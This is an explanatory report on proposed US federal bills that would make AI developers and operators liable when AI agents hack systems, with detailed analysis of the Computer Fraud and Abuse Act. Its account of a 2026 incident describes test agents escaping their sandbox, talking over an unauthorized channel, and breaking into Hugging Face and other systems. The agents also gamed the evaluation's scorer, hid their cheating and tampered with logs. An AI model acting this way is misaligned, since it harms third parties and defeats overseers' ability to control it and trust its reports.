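# Federal bills to make companies liable for reckless AI agents: what they would do, and the arguments for and against

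## AI agents, the hacking incidents of 2026 and the legal terms

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Disclosures of other incidents followed, and members of the US Congress proposed making the companies that build and run such agents civilly and criminally liable. The central proposal is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, 2026. It would amend the main federal statute against hacking. Much of the argument over this bill and its rivals concerns fault, meaning what a company must have intended, known or overlooked to be held responsible for its software's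 actions.

### Developers, operators and third parties

An AI agent works toward a goal by taking a series of steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account, using the result of each step to choose the next. It can continue for days without further instructions, whereas a chatbot waits for a new question after each answer. The person who set the goal may not read any of the steps, so a lawful instruction can lead to an act that would be a crime if a person did it.

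The developer is the person or company that designs, trains or substantially modifies the AI system. The operator is the person or company that runs an agent for its own purposes; some bills use "deployer" for much the same role. Suppose a debt-collection firm licenses a model from an AI laboratory and sets an agent to trace overdue accounts. The agent gets into a hospital's network and shuts down the hospital's computers. The laboratory is the developer and the firm is the operator, and their contract can settle which of them bears which loss. The hospital and its patients are third parties who signed nothing and had no chance to ask for safeguards or to charge for the risk. Unless a statute helps them, their claim rests on tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. Tort law is mostly state law and mostly made by judges. The two defendants can also blame each other. The firm will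 say it could not see how the laboratory trained the model, and the laboratory will say it never knew what the firm would connect the model to.

A company that tests its own agents is both developer and operator, so it cannot blame a separate company for either role. OpenAI was in that position in July. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described an internal evaluation of its models. It had run the evaluation without some of the safeguards on its products to measure the most the models could do.

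### The Hugging Face intrusion

The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores models on how well they find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of its tasks may have no solution. OpenAI intended the agents to work without internet access and mostly apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out the same month.

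Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dated the attack from July 9 to July 13, though OpenAI later said it began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and July 13, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that a system of autonomous agents had attacked it but not whose agents they were. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An alert inside OpenAI flagged unusual activity on July 19. The company found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on July 21.

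Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, gives a different account, in which OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The disagreement may matter in court, but in both accounts the attack had been over for days before anyone at OpenAI knew whose agents had carried it out.

OpenAI gave records of the agents' activity to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and to Redwood Research, another safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three investigators produced from these records, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages over an improvised channel that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. Each agent in this count is one running copy of a model working on a task,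 so a handful of models can produce hundreds of agents. The figures cover only July 7 to July 13, the period OpenAI had asked the investigators to review.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained working credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) added that agents had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to users. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's review said the agents had run destructive cloud commands only in a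 mode that simulates the result.

Hugging Face was the main victim, and it lost mostly security and working time. It rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. Agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. By late July OpenAI had identified four accounts on four other services that its agents had entered during the incident. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face reported any physical injury. A court valuing this damage would consider repair bills and exposed data, which are less severe than the disasters that supporters of new legislation have in mind.

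Early and later accounts differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI first said they were looking for the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI later accepted that many agents had focused on the scorer, and noted that this did not raise their scores. Nobody at OpenAI stood to profit from the agents' actions.

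OpenAI's staff had seen early signs of the problem, which bears more directly on liability. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was using the improvised channel and that agents were on the internet when they should not have been. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same channel, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service. Engineers removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI says the people in charge of the July response did not know how significant the communication between agents was, but it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its investigators also found that some models had received rewards in training after exploiting their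 environment in unintended ways, which can reinforce that behavior.

### Government websites and other disclosures

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta, two of OpenAI's competitors, said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Following a report in the New York Times, Bacon (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, described the agents' attempts to get into the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commerce and Education departments.

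Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI's agents read publicly available information on two SEC websites and took data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials and no access to nonpublic information. More seriously, Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also reported activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but it could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI.

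These events differ legally. Reading a public page is ordinarily lawful, even if the reader ignores the site's usage policy. The attempt on the Education Department site is closer to the Hugging Face case, because federal hacking law punishes attempts as well as completed break-ins, provided that someone had the required state of mind.

The list of known incidents grew in November, when California sued OpenAI. According to Stanciuc's summary of the complaint, OpenAI told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. If the state proves the last allegation, the injured third parties include private individuals who may never have used an OpenAI product.

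### Why the incidents raised a legal question

No evidence has emerged that any person ordered these intrusions. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Yet liability under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), depends on the defendant's state of mind. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorized.

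Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the gap at a Senate hearing in late September. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports on the incident. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt."

The substitution matters because a company, though a legal person, acts and knows things only through people. Under federal law, it can be criminally liable for an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. During the attack, one agent's logged reasoning included the words "This is arguably unauthorized". That line would be powerful evidence if a human employee had written it, but coming from an agent it does not, by itself, establish what anyone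 at OpenAI knew. Some plaintiffs reject this distinction, including those in a September lawsuit that OpenAI calls meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

### Levels of fault

Lawyers use "mental state", or mens rea, for what an accused person must have intended, known or disregarded for an act to be a crime. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and that many state legislatures have drawn on, ranks four levels of fault. Civil courts use closely related terms. In each of the following versions of the hospital example, the hospital's computers go down. The versions differ only in what people at the debt-collection firm had in mind.

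A firm acts with intent (the Code's word is "purpose") when it wants to cause the outage. For example, a manager sends the agent to take the hospital offline to frighten it into paying.

A firm can act knowingly without wanting to cause harm. For example, the firm may prefer that the hospital stay open, but its engineers run the agent even though they have watched it work and are practically certain that it will bring the network down.

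Recklessness is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. For example, engineers would be reckless if they knew their agent had twice entered other organizations' systems, realized that next time it could disable something vital, and still left it running unwatched over a weekend to meet a deadline. A surgeon who knowingly takes a substantial risk for a good reason is not reckless, because the risk is justifiable.

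A person is negligent if they fail to take the care a reasonable person would, whether or not they noticed the risk. Here nobody at the firm thought about hospitals, but a careful firm would have read the agent's logs and limited its access. An ordinary lapse like this is enough for a civil suit, while criminal negligence under the Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care.

Proof of a higher level of fault also satisfies a lower one. The hardest levels to tell apart are recklessness and negligence, because the difference depends on whether somebody actually noticed the danger. In a large company, one team may have noticed it while another made the decision, as in OpenAI's account of May, June and July. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney who works on AI governance, argued to Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, and that a repetition would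 be at least "knowing". That probably goes too far, because a company can know that agents are able to break out of a test without being practically certain that they will do so in the next one. Still, the argument makes recklessness easier to allege after each new disclosure.

Strict liability is responsibility for harm without proof of fault. Suppose the debt-collection firm had tested the agent thoroughly, restricted it and monitored it constantly, but the hospital's computers still went down. Under a negligence rule, the hospital would probably lose against the firm. Under strict liability it would win, just as a demolition company's neighbor can win when careful blasting cracks a wall. The hospital would still have to prove that the agent caused the outage and that it suffered a loss as a result.

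### Civil and criminal liability

The injured party usually brings a civil case. The hospital, or a patient whose surgery it had to cancel, can sue the firm, the laboratory or both. Whoever sues must persuade the court that their account is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. If they win, they usually receive damages, which is money to compensate for the loss. The court can also issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop. Governments bring civil cases too. In its suit against OpenAI, California is seeking an injunction, the surrender of gains and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Because the case is civil, nobody can go to prison as a result of it.

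Only the government can bring a federal criminal case, and the prosecutor decides whether to pursue it, regardless of what the hospital wants. The prosecutor must prove every element of the crime, including the mental state, beyond a reasonable doubt, the highest standard of proof in American law. Offenders face punishments such as fines or imprisonment, and courts often order them to repay the victim as well.

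One event can lead to both a criminal and a civil case. If a jury acquits the debt-collection firm because it doubts that the engineers noticed the risk, the hospital can still sue over the same outage and win by showing that the engineers should have noticed it. In a criminal case, a court can fine a company but not imprison it, so a prison term in a statute applies only if prosecutors can also charge a person who works there.

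## What the AI Agent Accountability Act would change in federal hacking law

The bill that Senators Hawley and Murphy announced would amend the CFAA, which already makes it a crime to damage a computer recklessly. That offense would rarely cover a company that runs a dangerous agent carelessly, because the prosecutor must first prove that the defendant got into the computer on purpose. The bill appears to remove that obstacle for AI agents. It would base liability on the operator's choice to run the agent and the developer's choice of safeguards.

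### The damage offenses in the current law

The CFAA does not mention AI, though its official text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, lists amendments from 1986 to 2020. The law covers almost every machine that an agent could reach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014), it protects federal computers, bank computers and "computers connected to the Internet". It also covers computers abroad if their use affects US commerce.

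The statute distinguishes damage from loss. Damage is any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Deleting a file or knocking a server offline therefore counts as damage, but merely reading a confidential file does not, at least on a plain reading. Loss means the victim's reasonable costs, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion, the cost of restoring the system and revenue lost while the service is down. An intruder who only reads a file can therefore cause a large loss without causing any damage.

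Section 1030(a)(5) contains three damage offenses. Each has one requirement for what the defendant did and another for the harm that followed.

| Offense | The act | The harm | Longest prison term, first offense | Longest term after an earlier hacking conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intentionally causing damage | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year | 20 years |
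| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorization | Recklessly causing damage | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year | 20 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorization | Causing damage and loss, with no mental state required | 1 year | 10 years |

The six listed harms are losses of at least $5,000 within a year, actual or potential interference with someone's medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to a federal computer used for justice, defense or national security, and damage to ten or more computers within a year. In the hospital example, the canceled surgery would be enough, whatever the repairs cost. A defendant who intentionally damages a computer under (a)(5)(A) and knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury can get up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies. The court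 must order anyone convicted under the CFAA to forfeit personal property used in the crime.

Section 1030(a)(2) makes it a separate offense to obtain information from a computer without authorization. This fits the Hugging Face incident better in one respect, because the agents downloaded private code and the offense doesn't require damage. But it also requires intentional access. The maximum sentence is usually one year in prison, rising to five in some cases, such as when the information is worth more than $5,000 or the offender acted for commercial advantage.

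### Victims' lawsuits under the current law

A victim of hacking can sue under section 1030(g) for compensation and an injunction. The conduct must involve one of the first five listed harms, so damage to ten or more computers is not enough by itself. If the only listed harm is the $5,000 loss, the victim can recover only economic damages. In that case, a business could claim its repair bills, but an employee whose records the intruder read could not claim for distress. The victim must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

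These limits would not be a problem for a company like Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines and hire forensic specialists. But section 1030(g) allows suits only against someone who has violated the CFAA. The company would therefore have to prove the same mental state as a prosecutor, although the standard of proof is lower. If no human intended the intrusion, the civil claim fails for the same reason as the criminal charge.

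Section 1030(g) also rules out any action "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Congress added this exclusion in 2001. It prevents people hacked through a security flaw in an email program, for example, from suing the program's maker under the CFAA. An AI agent is also software, and a laboratory that releases one without adequate safeguards has arguably designed it negligently. The exclusion therefore blocks the CFAA claim that a victim of a runaway agent would most naturally make against the developer. It applies only to suits under section 1030(g), so it doesn't affect state tort claims.

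### Why an unintended intrusion fits these offenses badly

At a House hearing on December 2, 2026, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked where existing laws are inadequate "before we start writing new ones", according to White in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. He mentioned the laws against unauthorized access in particular. A prosecutor could, for example, try to charge OpenAI under the CFAA for the attack on Hugging Face.

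The statute applies to individuals, corporations and other legal entities, so OpenAI can be a defendant but its agents cannot. The prosecutor must then prove that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers. The prosecutor may be able to prove this, because people can access computers through software that acts without them. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. Morris had not wanted to disable anything, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. It held that the version of the CFAA then in force required intent to access the computers without authorization, but not intent to cause the damage.

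Morris, however, had written his program to get into other people's computers. The prosecution would probably fail on this point, because no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's. Sections (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) both require intentional access without authorization, and the Justice Department's guidance requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI's staff knew by late June that agents were communicating through a channel they were not supposed to have, but knowing that agents have escaped their restrictions does not amount to intending them to enter a particular company's servers.

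The CFAA's lower levels of fault apply only after the prosecutor has proved intentional access. An engineer who deliberately enters a competitor's server and crashes it by accident is guilty under (a)(5)(C), even if the crash was unforeseeable. If a company's AI agents enter and crash the same server against everyone's wishes, the company is not guilty under that provision, however careless it was, because the CFAA has no offense of carelessly causing a break-in.

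Under section (a)(5)(A), which does not mention access, the prosecutor would have to prove that the company intended the damage, which is harder still. It would not be enough that a company that starts a thousand agents surely knows they will transmit commands. The charge of obtaining information under (a)(2) fails for the same reason as charges under (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C).

Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit of the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". The CFAA is too narrow here, although security experts have long complained that it is too broad. Elimu Kajunju argues that repeated incidents make the next one a knowing act. That argument would help a prosecutor somewhat, but a jury would still have to infer from a company's general knowledge of what agents can do that it intentionally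 entered one victim's computers.

The gap exists only where no person wanted the break-in. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system steered the attacker toward the network that controlled the utility's equipment and tried thousands of passwords, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. A person who used AI this way against an American utility would be committing ordinary attempted hacking, and using AI would be no defense. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is much less useful against the company that built the AI.

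### The Senate hearing of September 30, 2026

Gaudette testified at "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", a hearing before a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The other four witnesses were Paul Ohm of Georgetown; Chris Painter of METR; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior; and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a former OpenAI researcher. Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

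Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, including the roughly 1,200 on the improvised channel. The agents spent days trying to hide their cheating, Painter said, and some tried to interfere with the logs. Such concealment complicates any law that depends on what a company knew, because an operator kept ignorant by its agents may have a defense. For developers, the bill's test is instead what the company ought to have known.

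Hawley, the chairman, used the hearing to argue for liability, summarizing the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". He gave the examples of an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley as at odds with much of the Republican Party and with the White House, where AI executives had signed voluntary safety commitments the day before the hearing. Republican Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. Democrats asked for mandatory safety standards, and Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough.

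Ohm made the proposal that bears most directly on the CFAA. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm suggested adding a private right of action to the statute, which would let consumers themselves sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. The CFAA already has a private right of action in section 1030(g). To be useful, the new one would have to let victims sue without proving that a human intended the intrusion, and Congress would have to lift the ban on negligent-design claims for AI agents. Congress might also need to change the $5,000 threshold, since a consumer's own share of the harm may be small.

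Ohm's other recommendations included strict liability when an agent causes death or serious physical injury. Ohm thought existing state and federal law might well cover the OpenAI incident, but told Liu to expect "a lot of confusing case law" unless Congress passed something clearer.

### Operators and reckless use

The senators announced their bill the next day. Hawley's announcement, distributed by Targeted News Service, describes legislation "to ensure AI agent operators and developers are held liable for hacking incidents". *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), written in Chinese, gives the fullest published summary of the provisions. An English paraphrase in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) largely agrees with it. Because both are summaries, they may omit details of the statutory wording that could decide a criminal case, such as the placement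 of an adverb.

For example, Mills writes that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, while 葉 writes that the operator would be liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause the damage or loss. These descriptions are consistent with at least three rules, which would treat the debt-collection firm from the hospital example quite differently.

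- The firm is liable if it knew that its agent would bring down somebody's computers. This standard is knowledge, and few companies would ever meet it. It would hardly improve on current law.
- The firm is liable if it knowingly ran the agent and consciously ignored the danger that the agent would hack someone. This standard is recklessness.
- The firm is liable if it knowingly ran the agent and the agent itself behaved recklessly. An agent has no mental state that the law recognizes, so a court would have to ask something like whether a person who did the same things would have been reckless. The firm would then answer for the agent's conduct however careful it had been, which is close to strict liability.

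The bill most likely requires the user, rather than the software, to have been reckless. According to Roll Call, Hawley said that the bill would make users liable for "reckless deployment", which describes a fault of the user. A court would also hesitate to imprison people for a program's recklessness without clear instructions from Congress.

If that reading is right, an operator could be guilty under the bill without intending any entry, provided that it consciously took the risk, whereas (a)(5)(B) of the CFAA requires a defendant to enter a computer intentionally and damage it recklessly. Both summaries also refer to damage *or* loss, whereas (a)(5)(B) requires damage and (a)(5)(C) requires both. If the final text keeps "or", the cost of investigating an intrusion could be enough even if the agent changed nothing. That would matter in a case like Hugging Face's, where the agents read and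 copied much more than they damaged.

### Developers and reasonable safeguards

Developers would face a different test. As 葉 summarizes it, a developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent hacking and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking. Hawley publicly described the standard as "reckless design", which does not match this summary because "reasonable" and "should have known" are standard negligence terms.

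Suppose a small company builds an agent to trace overdue accounts and never considers whether the agent could break into a network, though any competent engineer would have tested for that. The company has not been reckless, because it did not disregard a risk it knew about. It would be liable according to the published summary of the bill, but not according to Hawley's description.

Whether a developer knew its agents could hack may hardly matter for the largest laboratories. OpenAI knew, because it was running a benchmark that measures how well models exploit weaknesses in software. Any competitor that tests its models for the same ability also knows. The only remaining issue for these developers is whether their safeguards were reasonable, which is a question of ordinary care. In practice, the provision would therefore hold the companies that prompted it to a negligence standard, and the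 words "should have known" would mainly apply to developers that failed to test.

Mills uses the phrase "had reason to know", while 葉 uses "should have known". American tort lawyers often distinguish the two. A person has reason to know something if facts they already have point to it, and should know it if reasonable care would have included finding it out. The difference could affect how much developers test. Under "reason to know", a company that avoided testing might have fewer facts in its files that could be used against it, but it would gain no such advantage under "should have known".

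Negligence is a common basis for civil suits but is unusual in federal criminal law. It does have precedents, such as the Clean Water Act, under which a person who negligently discharges pollutants can go to prison for up to a year. Courts will normally follow Congress if it clearly chooses this standard. However, the bill may require more for a criminal conviction than for a civil judgment, and the summaries may have merged the two standards.

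Hawley's statements and the published summary describe three different liability standards. At the hearing, Hawley said "If you break it, you pay for it", which describes strict liability because a company would be liable even if it took every precaution. He also said "If you make that product in a reckless kind of way", which describes recklessness. The published summary of the developer provision describes negligence. Politicians don't have to use legal terms precisely, but supporters and critics of the bill could easily end up arguing about different standards.

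### The attorneys general

The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general bring cases against operators and developers who conspire or attempt to commit hacking offenses under the CFAA. For the federal government, this may mainly be a clarification, because the CFAA already punishes conspiracies and attempts and the Justice Department already prosecutes them. According to Roll Call, Hawley said the bill would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

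Conspiracy and attempt also fit badly with the rest of the bill. A conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, and an attempt normally requires an intention to commit one, so attempted negligence makes little sense. This power would therefore be most useful against people who wanted their agents to hack, who are the easiest defendants to reach under current law.

The bill would give states a new role. Today a state can sue under section 1030(g) if its own computers suffer damage or loss, because the CFAA counts government entities as persons, but it has no special power to sue on behalf of its residents. Congress has given state attorneys general civil enforcement powers under other federal laws, including the one on children's online privacy. Letting them prosecute federal crimes, which federal prosecutors ordinarily do, would be a much bigger change. The verb in 葉's summary, 起訴,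 can mean either to prosecute or to sue, so the extent of the change depends on the bill's wording. Civil enforcement is the more plausible meaning, and it would add as many as fifty enforcers who need not share the Justice Department's priorities.

Murphy's statement emphasized punishment more than Hawley's did. Murphy said that hacking is a crime and that the companies responsible and their executives must face penalties, which for executives could include prison.

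### What the summaries leave open

Neither summary gives the bill's definition of an AI agent. A narrow definition might require a system that plans its own steps over a long period. A broad one might include a simple script that fills out web forms, which could extend the bill well beyond companies like OpenAI. The definition of a developer is just as important because of open-weight models, which users can download, run on their own hardware and strip of safeguards. If someone removes the safeguards and the altered agent attacks a bank, the bill would need to settle whether the original developer's safeguards were reasonable even though anyone could remove them, and whether the person who removed them also counts as a developer.

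The summary of the developer provision does not mention actual harm, so under a literal reading a company could be liable for inadequate safeguards before its agent had hacked anybody. The omission is probably due to the summary's brevity, since the senators' announcement refers to liability for "hacking incidents". The bill would still have to define how closely the missing safeguard must be connected to the break-in, because agents often get around several restrictions on the way to a target, and better safeguards at one point might have made no difference.

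Penalties are another gap, because the CFAA sets a separate range for each offense and a new offense would need its own. If Congress treated reckless operation like (a)(5)(B), the maximum for a first offense would be five years in prison when a listed harm occurred. If it treated the developer provision like (a)(5)(C), the maximum would be one year. Unless the bill makes an exception, any conviction under section 1030 also triggers forfeiture of personal property used in the crime, and prosecutors might argue that this includes the servers that ran the agents.

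葉's summary mentions civil as well as criminal liability but does not say who could sue. If the bill only adds its new offenses to section 1030, victims could probably sue under section 1030(g), subject to its thresholds, its two-year deadline, and the ban on suits for negligent design. A developer would argue that the ban covers claims about missing safeguards. The victim would reply that Congress cannot have created civil liability for developers and left in place a sentence that cancels it. The drafters could prevent this dispute by adding one line that exempts AI agents from the ban. Without that line, only the attorneys general might be able to enforce the developer provision in civil court, and the bill would still lack Ohm's private right of action.

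The bill could also make security testers liable for access they did not intend. The CFAA exempts lawful work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but it has no general exemption for private security researchers. A company that hires testers authorizes their access, which makes it legal. Researchers who act in good faith without permission depend largely on a Justice Department policy against prosecuting them, which Bailey helped develop. If a testing firm runs an agent on a client's network with the client's consent and the agent enters another company's system, the firm has a good defense under current law because it never intended to go there. Under the bill, the firm would be liable if it had been reckless, even though its client had consented to the test.

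AI companies' tests of their own models raise a similar issue. OpenAI deliberately left out some safeguards in its July evaluation, and companies and governments use tests of that kind to learn how dangerous a model is. A sensible rule would require the test environment to be secure without requiring the model to refuse to hack. "Reasonable safeguards" could be read that way, but a company planning a test would have to guess how a jury would apply the phrase.

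Bailey's broader doubt is that laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. An AI-specific offense could become outdated, and it would treat a reckless company differently depending on whether its software counted as an AI agent. Congress could instead make it a crime to recklessly cause unauthorized access with any kind of software. That would be neutral, but it would expose many ordinary programmers and researchers to a statute whose breadth already worries them. A narrow rule for agents seems less risky, provided that the definition of an agent is tight.

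No version of the bill could support a prosecution over the events of July 2026, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was not a crime when it took place. Courts also presume that new civil liability applies only to later conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

### The bill's status

Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Roll Call, in an article published early on October 1, called the bill upcoming and reported that Hawley had announced plans for it on September 29. Hawley's October 1 release uses the word "announce" in its headline. LaCasse, citing Axios, wrote on October 2 that the senators had announced plans to introduce the bill. But Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that they "have introduced legislation", and Mills described it both ways in a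 single article.

The AI Agent Accountability Act has been announced, but it is not certain that it has been introduced. A senator introduces a bill by formally submitting it to the Senate, which gives it a number and normally refers it to a committee. Reporters often use "introduced" more loosely for any bill that a politician has made public. Neither 葉 nor Mills gives a bill number, and the sponsors' own word fits an announcement better than a formal introduction.

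The distinction will soon matter much less in practice. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Hawley and Murphy would then have to introduce the measure in the new Congress, whether or not they had introduced it in this one, and they could change the text first. Both senators' terms run until 2031. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on December 2 that in the House, Democrats are planning investigations of AI companies and new regulation in response to the hacks, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws.

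## Other liability bills and drafts before Congress

The AI Agent Accountability Act covers only hacking and relies partly on prosecutors to enforce it. Most of the other proposals would let injured people sue over a much wider range of harms. Members of Congress wrote all but one of these other proposals before the attack on Hugging Face, often with children's use of chatbots in mind, and some apply to runaway agents better than others.

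### The AI LEAD Act

Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) with Hawley on September 29, 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill relies on product liability, the part of tort law that holds sellers liable for defective products. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product, and a plaintiff who loses that argument usually has to prove ordinary negligence. The bill would settle the question for AI systems by classifying them as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, lists that provision first.

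The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) defines an AI system as any software that can make or support predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions by machine learning, statistical models or "other algorithmic or computational methods". That covers agents and chatbots, and probably a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. This definition would avoid disputes over whether a program was autonomous enough to count as an agent, but it would also apply a federal product law to a great deal of ordinary software.

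The definition of harm is just as broad. Besides death, injury and property damage, it includes emotional distress, damage to reputation and financial loss. The inclusion of financial loss matters most to victims of hacking. Under most states' product liability rules, plaintiffs usually cannot recover purely financial losses, which include most of the cost of investigating an intrusion and rebuilding servers.

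A claimant can win against a developer on any of four grounds, each by a preponderance of the evidence.

**Careless design.** The claimant must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system, that this caused the harm, and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk. In the hospital example, the hospital might show that the laboratory could have stopped its agent from using passwords nobody had given it, without making the agent much less useful. This is harder to show when an agent has already got around several restrictions, because the laboratory will argue that the agent would have got around one more.

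**Failure to warn.** The developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen. It need not warn of a danger that is obvious to an ordinary user, though the bill presumes that no danger is obvious to a user under 18. Warnings go to the customer, but a third party can still rely on this ground. The hospital could argue that the debt-collection firm would have restricted the agent if the laboratory had warned that the agent could break into networks.

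**Express warranty.** The developer would be liable if it made a factual statement or promise about the system that turned out to be false, and this caused the harm. If the laboratory advertised that its agent could not leave the customer's own network, the hospital would not need to prove that the laboratory was careless.

**Strict liability** applies if the system was in a defective condition and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care" and had no contract with the claimant.

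Strict liability here is narrower than for the demolition company, because the claimant must still prove a defect. How much narrower depends on how courts read the bill, which applies the alternative-design requirement to careless-design claims but does not mention it in the strict liability provision. If courts read that provision on its own, plaintiffs could sue under it without proving carelessness or a better design, and few would bring the harder careless-design claim. If courts apply the requirement to both, strict liability will come close to negligence, since a developer that overlooked a reasonable and safer design has usually been careless.

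The gap probably arose because the drafters borrowed from two summaries of law that the American Law Institute published decades apart. The strict liability provision closely follows the institute's 1965 summary of tort law. The alternative-design test follows its 1998 summary of product liability, which was written partly to replace the older approach to design.

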